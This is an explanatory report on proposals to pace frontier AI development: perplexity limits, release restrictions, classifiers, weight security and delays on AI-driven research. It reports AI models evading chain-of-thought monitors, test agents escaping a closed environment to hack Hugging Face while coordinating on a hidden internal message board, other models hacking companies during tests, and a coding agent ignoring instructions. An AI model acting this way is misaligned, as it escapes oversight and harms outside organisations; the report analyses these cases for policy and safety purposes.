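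Developers can also check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A second AI system usually does the reading and flags anything suspicious. This check is also getting weaker. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading these monitors. Mowshowitz expects the monitors to have little value soon where it matters most, though he thinks they can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

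### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to add a measure that doesn't depend on choosing the right tasks. In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. He argues that pretraining improves this prediction and that most new abilities emerge during pretraining, while later stages such as reinforcement learning bring out abilities the model already has.

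The measure is called log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. These multiply to 0.04, the natural logarithm of 0.04 is about −3.22, and L is 3.22 / 4, or 0.80. Perplexity itself is eᴸ, in this case about 2.2. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

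OpenAI calculates the score on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. The table's third column converts each score into the typical (geometric average) probability the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
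| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The differences look tiny, but Pachocki says the advance at 0.76 was abrupt. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to this model, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly. The fall from 0.76 to the middle of the next window is slightly smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

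Pachocki also expects progress to speed up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's score already improved much faster in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not quickly enough to keep up.

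He proposes a series of agreed limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. To pass the first limit, they would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Developers would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

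Pachocki does not name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, but his figures narrow the choice. A limit at 0.8 would come too late for OpenAI, which already has a model at about 0.76. The limit would have to be above 0.70 to take effect before the next group of new abilities.

The condition for passing the limit is much vaguer than the measure. A successor to today's monitors could be a published method, a working product, or a system that catches some stated share of attempted sabotage. Developers would need to agree on one of these, and on who runs the test, before any of them reached the limit. Otherwise a company that wanted to continue could call any new monitor a successor.

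### What is good about the measure

Perplexity has a practical advantage over most capability tests because developers can predict it. The score falls fairly smoothly during training, and developers can estimate a large run's final score from smaller runs. An inspector could therefore stop a run when it reached the limit. Abilities such as hacking are much harder to forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

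A perplexity limit would also hold up better than a compute cap as training methods improve, because it applies to the result of training. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity. He doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it "directionally much better than just compute", according to Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to Pachocki's essay.

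Sandbagging should also be less of a worry. Developers calculate the score from the probabilities of the base model, the version before any training in how to behave, so the model doesn't choose answers that it could get wrong on purpose. A company could still manipulate the score.

In an encouraging first response from another company, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could compare the two because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Mowshowitz thinks other companies should publish their scores even if they can't yet be compared between companies, since the trend within one company's models is already useful.

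### What the measure misses

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Mint's *Explained* quotes the most serious one, that the score doesn't count advances made outside pretraining. For example, teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity.

OpenAI's record shows how large this gap can be. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's gains in that time came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built something much like GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the score may be a better guide to models in 2026 than it was in 2024 and 2025.

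Some of that flat stretch may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

Tokenisers matter a lot because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose one company's tokeniser splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and its model scores 0.80, for a total loss of 200. A second company's tokeniser splits the same text into 200 longer tokens. If its model predicts the whole text equally well, the total loss is again 200, but the score is 1.00. The second model would look weaker than GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's table. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that anyone can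 lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size.

Suleyman suggests that companies may have to report bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the original text:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example then score 0.29. This solves the tokeniser problem, but developers would still need a common test text. OpenAI's text is its own code, and a very capable model could do badly on it if it was trained mainly on other material. If a neutral body published a test text, developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. The body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test itself on companies' base models, which they guard closely.

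A model with a better score also isn't always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model which becomes more confident needs a matching rise in accuracy to get a better score. Suppose a model choosing between two continuations is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 scores 0.70, which is worse, because confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply. A limit on perplexity would therefore treat the more accurate model as the weaker one. Large base models are usually not this overconfident, but small differences near a limit could easily come from calibration.

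Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Some code, such as an arbitrary variable name, is unpredictable however intelligent the reader is. A model that improved from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's text would have removed 38% of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects improvements in the score to get smaller near the minimum, while each one brings a larger leap in intelligence. Successive limits would then have to be closer and closer together, and small measurement errors would matter more.

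Finally, the link between scores and abilities is a correlation in one company's models. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt that mathematical ability jumped at about 0.76, but asks how much of the jump the score explains, since everything else about the models was improving too. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" is therefore important. Perplexity looks useful as an early warning about pretraining, but a limit that relied on it alone would mostly push developers towards the kinds of progress it can't detect.

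### Limits relative to people

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and to relax the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they would limit even well-behaved systems because a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding might still be beyond human control.

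Altman and Brockman back perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison with IQ is a bit misleading, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, while a log-perplexity of 0.70 can only be compared with human ability at predicting that text. A limit relative to people would need tests that people can also take, and models keep saturating those tests.

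Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI could at least begin testing this condition now, and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra are already discouraging. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would protect cautious companies from falling behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their proposal can't yet provide that protection because it doesn't specify a limit or who would enforce it.

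### Thresholds set by an agency

A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei had published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI. The fifth, on the pace of development, would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute. He had already called in June for mandatory testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

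A qualified agency with legal power would set the thresholds, so companies would no longer be the only judges of their own safeguards. Diario TI reports that he gives CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing, as an example, and that he proposes no values. Altman and Brockman don't propose any either, but he does say who should choose them. Amodei also welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability.

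Capability thresholds would cover gains that compute caps and perplexity miss, including better reasoning and better harnesses, as long as the agency tested the complete product. They are harder to apply to training, because the agency can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It could test copies of the partly trained model during the run, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Perplexity might help the agency decide when to run those tests, as an early warning rather than the limit itself.

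The agency would also face the problems of testing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts that they would constrain the major companies, because those companies already test their models and use outside testers. He doesn't know how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Independent auditors would help only if they could decide what the report must contain and reject one that fell short.

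Other critics want a limit that companies can't get lifted by improving their safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". Under a ban, regulators wouldn't have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, but they would still have to decide which systems are too powerful to control, ideally before those systems are built. They would need better tests than they have now to do that.

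## What do restrictions on release achieve?

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer usually limits who can use it rather than deleting it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A company can impose such a restriction in a day, without a treaty or new chips. But the model still exists, and its developer can still use it.

### Holding a model back

The most complete restriction is not to release the model at all. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that its text generator GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish, then released it in stages, finishing that November. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* raises the possibility that Anthropic copied this as a marketing method when it withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026. But Anthropic gave more support for its decision than OpenAI had. It claimed that Mythos had found thousands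 of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Outsiders can check these claims once developers fix the flaws and publish the details.

On 30 November Amodei announced three delays, which some headlines reported as one. Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, limited the internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Only the last restricts release, and it lasts until a condition is met rather than until a set date. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

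Customers had lost little by then, because Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't check a delay when only the company knows the original schedule. It also reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. That earlier delay is better evidence that a company will give up an advantage to be cautious, because from April everyone knew the model existed and could see that it wasn't for sale.

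### Approved users

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. In June it invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, among them water and power companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

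By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through a verification programme (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it has divided into two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specially for finding flaws and proving that an attacker could exploit them. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for how often each model carries out a set of requests from people doing defensive work:

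| Access | Model | Requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Approved users, earlier model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

TechRadar could not verify these numbers. The requests were probably among the riskier ones, because Blue would be of little use if it refused 98% of ordinary security work. If so, approval for Blue makes very little difference for the most dangerous requests, and the vetting for Red matters far more.

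OpenAI released Astra in the same way in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI offers looser safeguards through Daybreak. On the day the rollout began, OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). This partly answers the complaint that vetted access favours large companies.

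Many organisations benefit without using the models themselves. In August, OpenAI named 16 partners, including IBM and CrowdStrike, which run the models for their clients. The safeguards can include identity checks, activity logs and a defined scope for each test. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) points out that these vary between engagements, so "vetted access" doesn't mean any fixed level of protection.

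Each new partner also adds a way for the wrong person to get in. If 200 organisations have access and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

A stolen account is much less serious than a stolen model, because the developer can close the account as soon as it notices the theft. But a few hours of access may be enough to find a valuable flaw.

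### Refusals and classifiers

Everyone outside these programmes gets a model with safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A classifier has to find a few malicious requests among an enormous number of harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests but also blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones. The developer can make the classifier more lenient, but then it will miss more malicious requests.

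Attackers also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic has built an automated system to find them first, aiming to match the combined findings of hundreds of outsiders who had taken part in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early. The comparison covered only its classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself. At the end of November, the company still considered its misuse classifiers too weak for its next models.

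### Withdrawal, and who can order it

If safeguards fail, a developer can withdraw a model that customers reach over the internet. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department put both models under export controls. A partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was but had to take both models offline.

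The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that by then Anthropic had added classifiers that block more cyber tasks. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls the first major case of the United States applying export law directly to AI models instead of chips.

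In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied, but Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His objection has some merit, because export law is poorly suited to this purpose. It restricts which foreigners can have a technology, while the worry about Fable was that its safeguards didn't work, whoever used it.

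Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the European Union, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If it earned the same in the second half, its maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion.

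The Commission can begin with requests for documents, which need not become public. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The order that took Fable away from European customers came from the US government, about seven weeks before the Commission's powers began. Neither government could take away an open-weight model like this, because people would already have copies on their own computers.

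### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction loses most of its value once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without a classifier. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months.

To measure the lag, Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and compares the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached the same score. If a closed model first scores 150 in March and an open-weight model does so in July, the lag at that score is four months. Epoch averages many such comparisons to get its estimate.

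The British government's AI Security Institute measures the lag in cyber abilities separately, and there are good reasons for its figure to differ from Epoch's. Open-weight models may lag more or less in hacking than in mathematics or general knowledge, and an average hides the difference. The results of hacking tests also depend heavily on the harness. The Institute can test some closed models before release, so it would measure the lag from an earlier date. If open-weight developers tune their models to popular public benchmarks, the general lag will look shorter than it is. For a decision about a model like Mythos, a good cyber figure is more useful than a general one.

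Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so his estimate is hard to reconcile with a four-month lag unless benchmarks overstate the abilities of the models that are catching up.

A hold can also affect when open-weight models catch up. An open-weight equivalent would have been due in August if the four-month lag runs from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, or in October if it runs from June, when the public could first buy Fable. The later date is more plausible if open-weight developers rely on distillation, since they need access to a strong model before they can train on its answers. If they rely on their own research, a hold only gives them time to catch up. Critics of the June shutdown made this complaint about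 Chinese developers.

The extra time helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws that defenders have found in widely used software with Claude's help. But as Help Net Security notes, finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A water company that takes a year to update its systems will still be exposed when a four-month head start ends.

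### Stolen weights

Theft could end that head start overnight. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in 27 minutes. A company can slow this down by capping the traffic that leaves its data centre. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing. Once the copy was complete, the thief could use the model as freely as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model, and the developer couldn't withdraw it.

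Anthropic treats this as a serious risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that better protection for its weights was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for postponing pretraining. Mathur describes new, highly restricted computing clusters for Anthropic's most sensitive models, and reports that staff have repaired over 18,000 flaws in the software Anthropic uses internally. Amodei thinks AI is uncovering flaws on a similar scale throughout the industry. A thief needs only one route to the weights, though most of the 18,000 flaws probably didn't provide one.

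Rodriguez raises a general problem with waiting until a model shows dangerous abilities. By then the model exists, so somebody could steal it, or it might try to escape.

### Harm before release

Developers can restrict which tools a model has, as well as who can use it. A model without internet access can write an attack, but somebody else has to carry it out. Removing tools takes away much of an agent's value to customers, so this restriction is easier to justify during internal tests, as long as the isolation works.

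In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of what should have been a closed environment and onto the internet. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face while looking for a solution to one of the test problems. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI took days to discover this. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

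OpenAI employees later said at Black Hat USA, a security conference, that the agents had set up a message board inside the company's network and worked together there without the staff knowing. Their posts led to the attack, Engadget reports. No customer had asked for any of this, so checks on customers couldn't have prevented it.

Companies other than OpenAI also had this problem. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases that came to light in 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Meta's Muse reached the internet and hacked a company because someone had misconfigured a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

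Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. For misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about, or that appears only in particular situations, the company considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use. This is plausible, since a company's own agents may have access to its code and training systems. Restrictions on release therefore mostly address the other danger, misuse. They can make it harder for customers to use a strong model as a weapon, at least until an open-weight equivalent appears, but they do not limit how powerful the model inside the company becomes.

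The law that Amodei proposes would cover that model too. He wants a defined procedure for blocking internal training and deployment as well as releases, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is still so weak. Even so, he would rather have the government make those judgements than the companies.

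## Can AI be kept from building its own successors?

A company can keep a strong model away from customers and still use it to build a stronger one. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing RSI as "a broad spectrum of activities". At the mild end, Anthropic has for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on its chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, which Amodei calls full RSI, a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

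Even partial automation of AI research is a problem for any plan to stop AI at a set level of ability. Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away at the old rate of progress, and a regulator needs six months to write a test for it and agree on a limit. If AI doubles the rate, the ability arrives just as the test and limit are ready. If AI triples it, the ability arrives two months before they are. Caps on single training runs would also become ineffective sooner, because better methods would arrive faster.

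A capable enough model might also sabotage the research, or align the next model to itself instead of to people. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives these risks as one reason to keep the newest models out of AI research.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, Tech Trenches reports. People still supervise this work, and the share doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the research. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work, the research as a whole might be only slightly faster.

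METR measured the speed of Anthropic's progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain.

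The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three (codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

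Anthropic's earlier estimates had not shown a sustained doubling. They were at least 1.5× in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7× in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it included newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic's employees give far higher numbers. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI makes a fraction f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the total speed rises by a factor of

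1 / (1 − f + f/12)

The total doubles when f is about 55%. A real 12-fold gain on just over half of the work is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, if the rest consists of things like waiting for experiments to finish. But METR (2026) had already questioned this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

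The index has weaknesses too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder, vaguer work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Tech Trenches complains that Claude often got worse for its writer, a customer, during the months when METR found it improving. One of its examples is that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code for about a month. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the product, but it is weak evidence about what the models can do at full effort.

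A bigger difficulty is that outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of the conclusions but defends the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is valid, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the question that matters most for a limit.

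### Whether the process can sustain itself

Research can become twice as fast without running away. Suppose each generation of models makes research s times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes d times as much work. If the last generation took T months, the next one takes

T × d / s

months. With s = 1.5 and d = 2, a generation that took 12 months leads to one that takes 16, and progress slows down. With s = 2 and d = 1.5, the next generation takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and in theory an endless series of generations fits into 48 months. In practice the company would run out of chips, data or something else first.

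Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. METR's newer finding doesn't contradict this, because AI can give research a large one-off boost without making each generation arrive sooner than the last. People at Anthropic told METR that the speed-up still comes mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times as it got more information.

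Forecasts of full automation have less evidence behind them. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Six months of growth from almost nothing is weak evidence for this, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. But forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial one, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, which would mean it did so before any outsider had measured how close it was.

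### Making companies wait

Amodei's main proposal for preventing full RSI is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer. Safety work would be exempt. Diario TI notes that the law would cover only frontier companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a definition of these companies that Anthropic proposed in June. It includes companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

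Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which it calls an experiment. Its staff can use a new model for alignment and security work as soon as the company approves it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

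If a company produces a frontier model every 180 days, a 14-day wait leaves each one usable for 92% of its time as the newest model. During the wait, researchers still have the previous model. If the new one would make them s times as fast, a wait of W days postpones the next generation by

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. METR's doubling compares research with all of today's AI help to research in 2024 and 2025, so the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller than s = 2.

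| Wait | Share of a 180-day cycle in which the new model is usable | Delay if the new model makes research 1.25× as fast | Delay if it makes research 2× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 67% | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 50% | 18 days | 45 days |

The delay grows with s, which is an advantage of this brake. A company loses little time while new models are only slightly better at research, and much more once each model greatly speeds up work on the next.

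Häggström finds the 14-day offer so small that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a model it could no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would delay that model by 84 days, but only if all progress stopped during each wait. If researchers carry on with the previous model and s is 2, the delay is 42 days, compared with 270 days for six 90-day waits. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. He would prefer the company to abandon the project.

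In August, Lifland and colleagues published proposals that would go considerably further. They would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. With that delay and a 180-day cycle, researchers could never use the newest model. For the first half of each cycle they couldn't use the previous model either, so they would have to use one from two generations back.

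All of these rules need a clear starting date and trigger. Developers keep training a model after pretraining, so a company has some freedom to decide when the model is finished. It could also improve its models in small steps, so that none is "significantly" better than the last. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart. A 90-day wait would keep the company's researchers about three months behind the newest model at all times if each of these models counted, but it might hardly ever apply if none did.

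Nobody outside Anthropic currently checks whether it follows the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches compares the rule to the written instructions programmers give coding agents, and says one of the writer's own agents ignored such instructions twice. Anthropic would be easier to believe if it recorded which jobs used the new model and let an auditor read the record. Amodei concedes that self-regulation is not enough, but he has not yet named a bill or a sponsor for the speed limit.

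### Starting the next model later

Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no safety incident prompted this, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's doubled pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did before.

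Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so pretraining may begin in January with better methods than it would have had in November, and the company could recover some of the lost time. The staff transfers may matter more in the long run. Anthropic has moved dozens of people from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100.

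The delay itself is probably real. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed it to investors on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay as a business risk and gave its length as "more than a month".

### Moving compute out of research

A waiting period limits which models can do research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, would rather limit the computing power available for research. AI systems that do research run on chips, so this would restrict both how many experiments are run and how many AI systems can design them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first disclose how they use their chips and then move most of them to other work.

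A company would first log who ran each job on its chips, which model the job used, how long it took and whether the results went into training. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and employees would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work would include experimenting with algorithms and data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI to help with these. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

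Larsen and Dean give an example of such a disclosure before and after a reallocation. The figures add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
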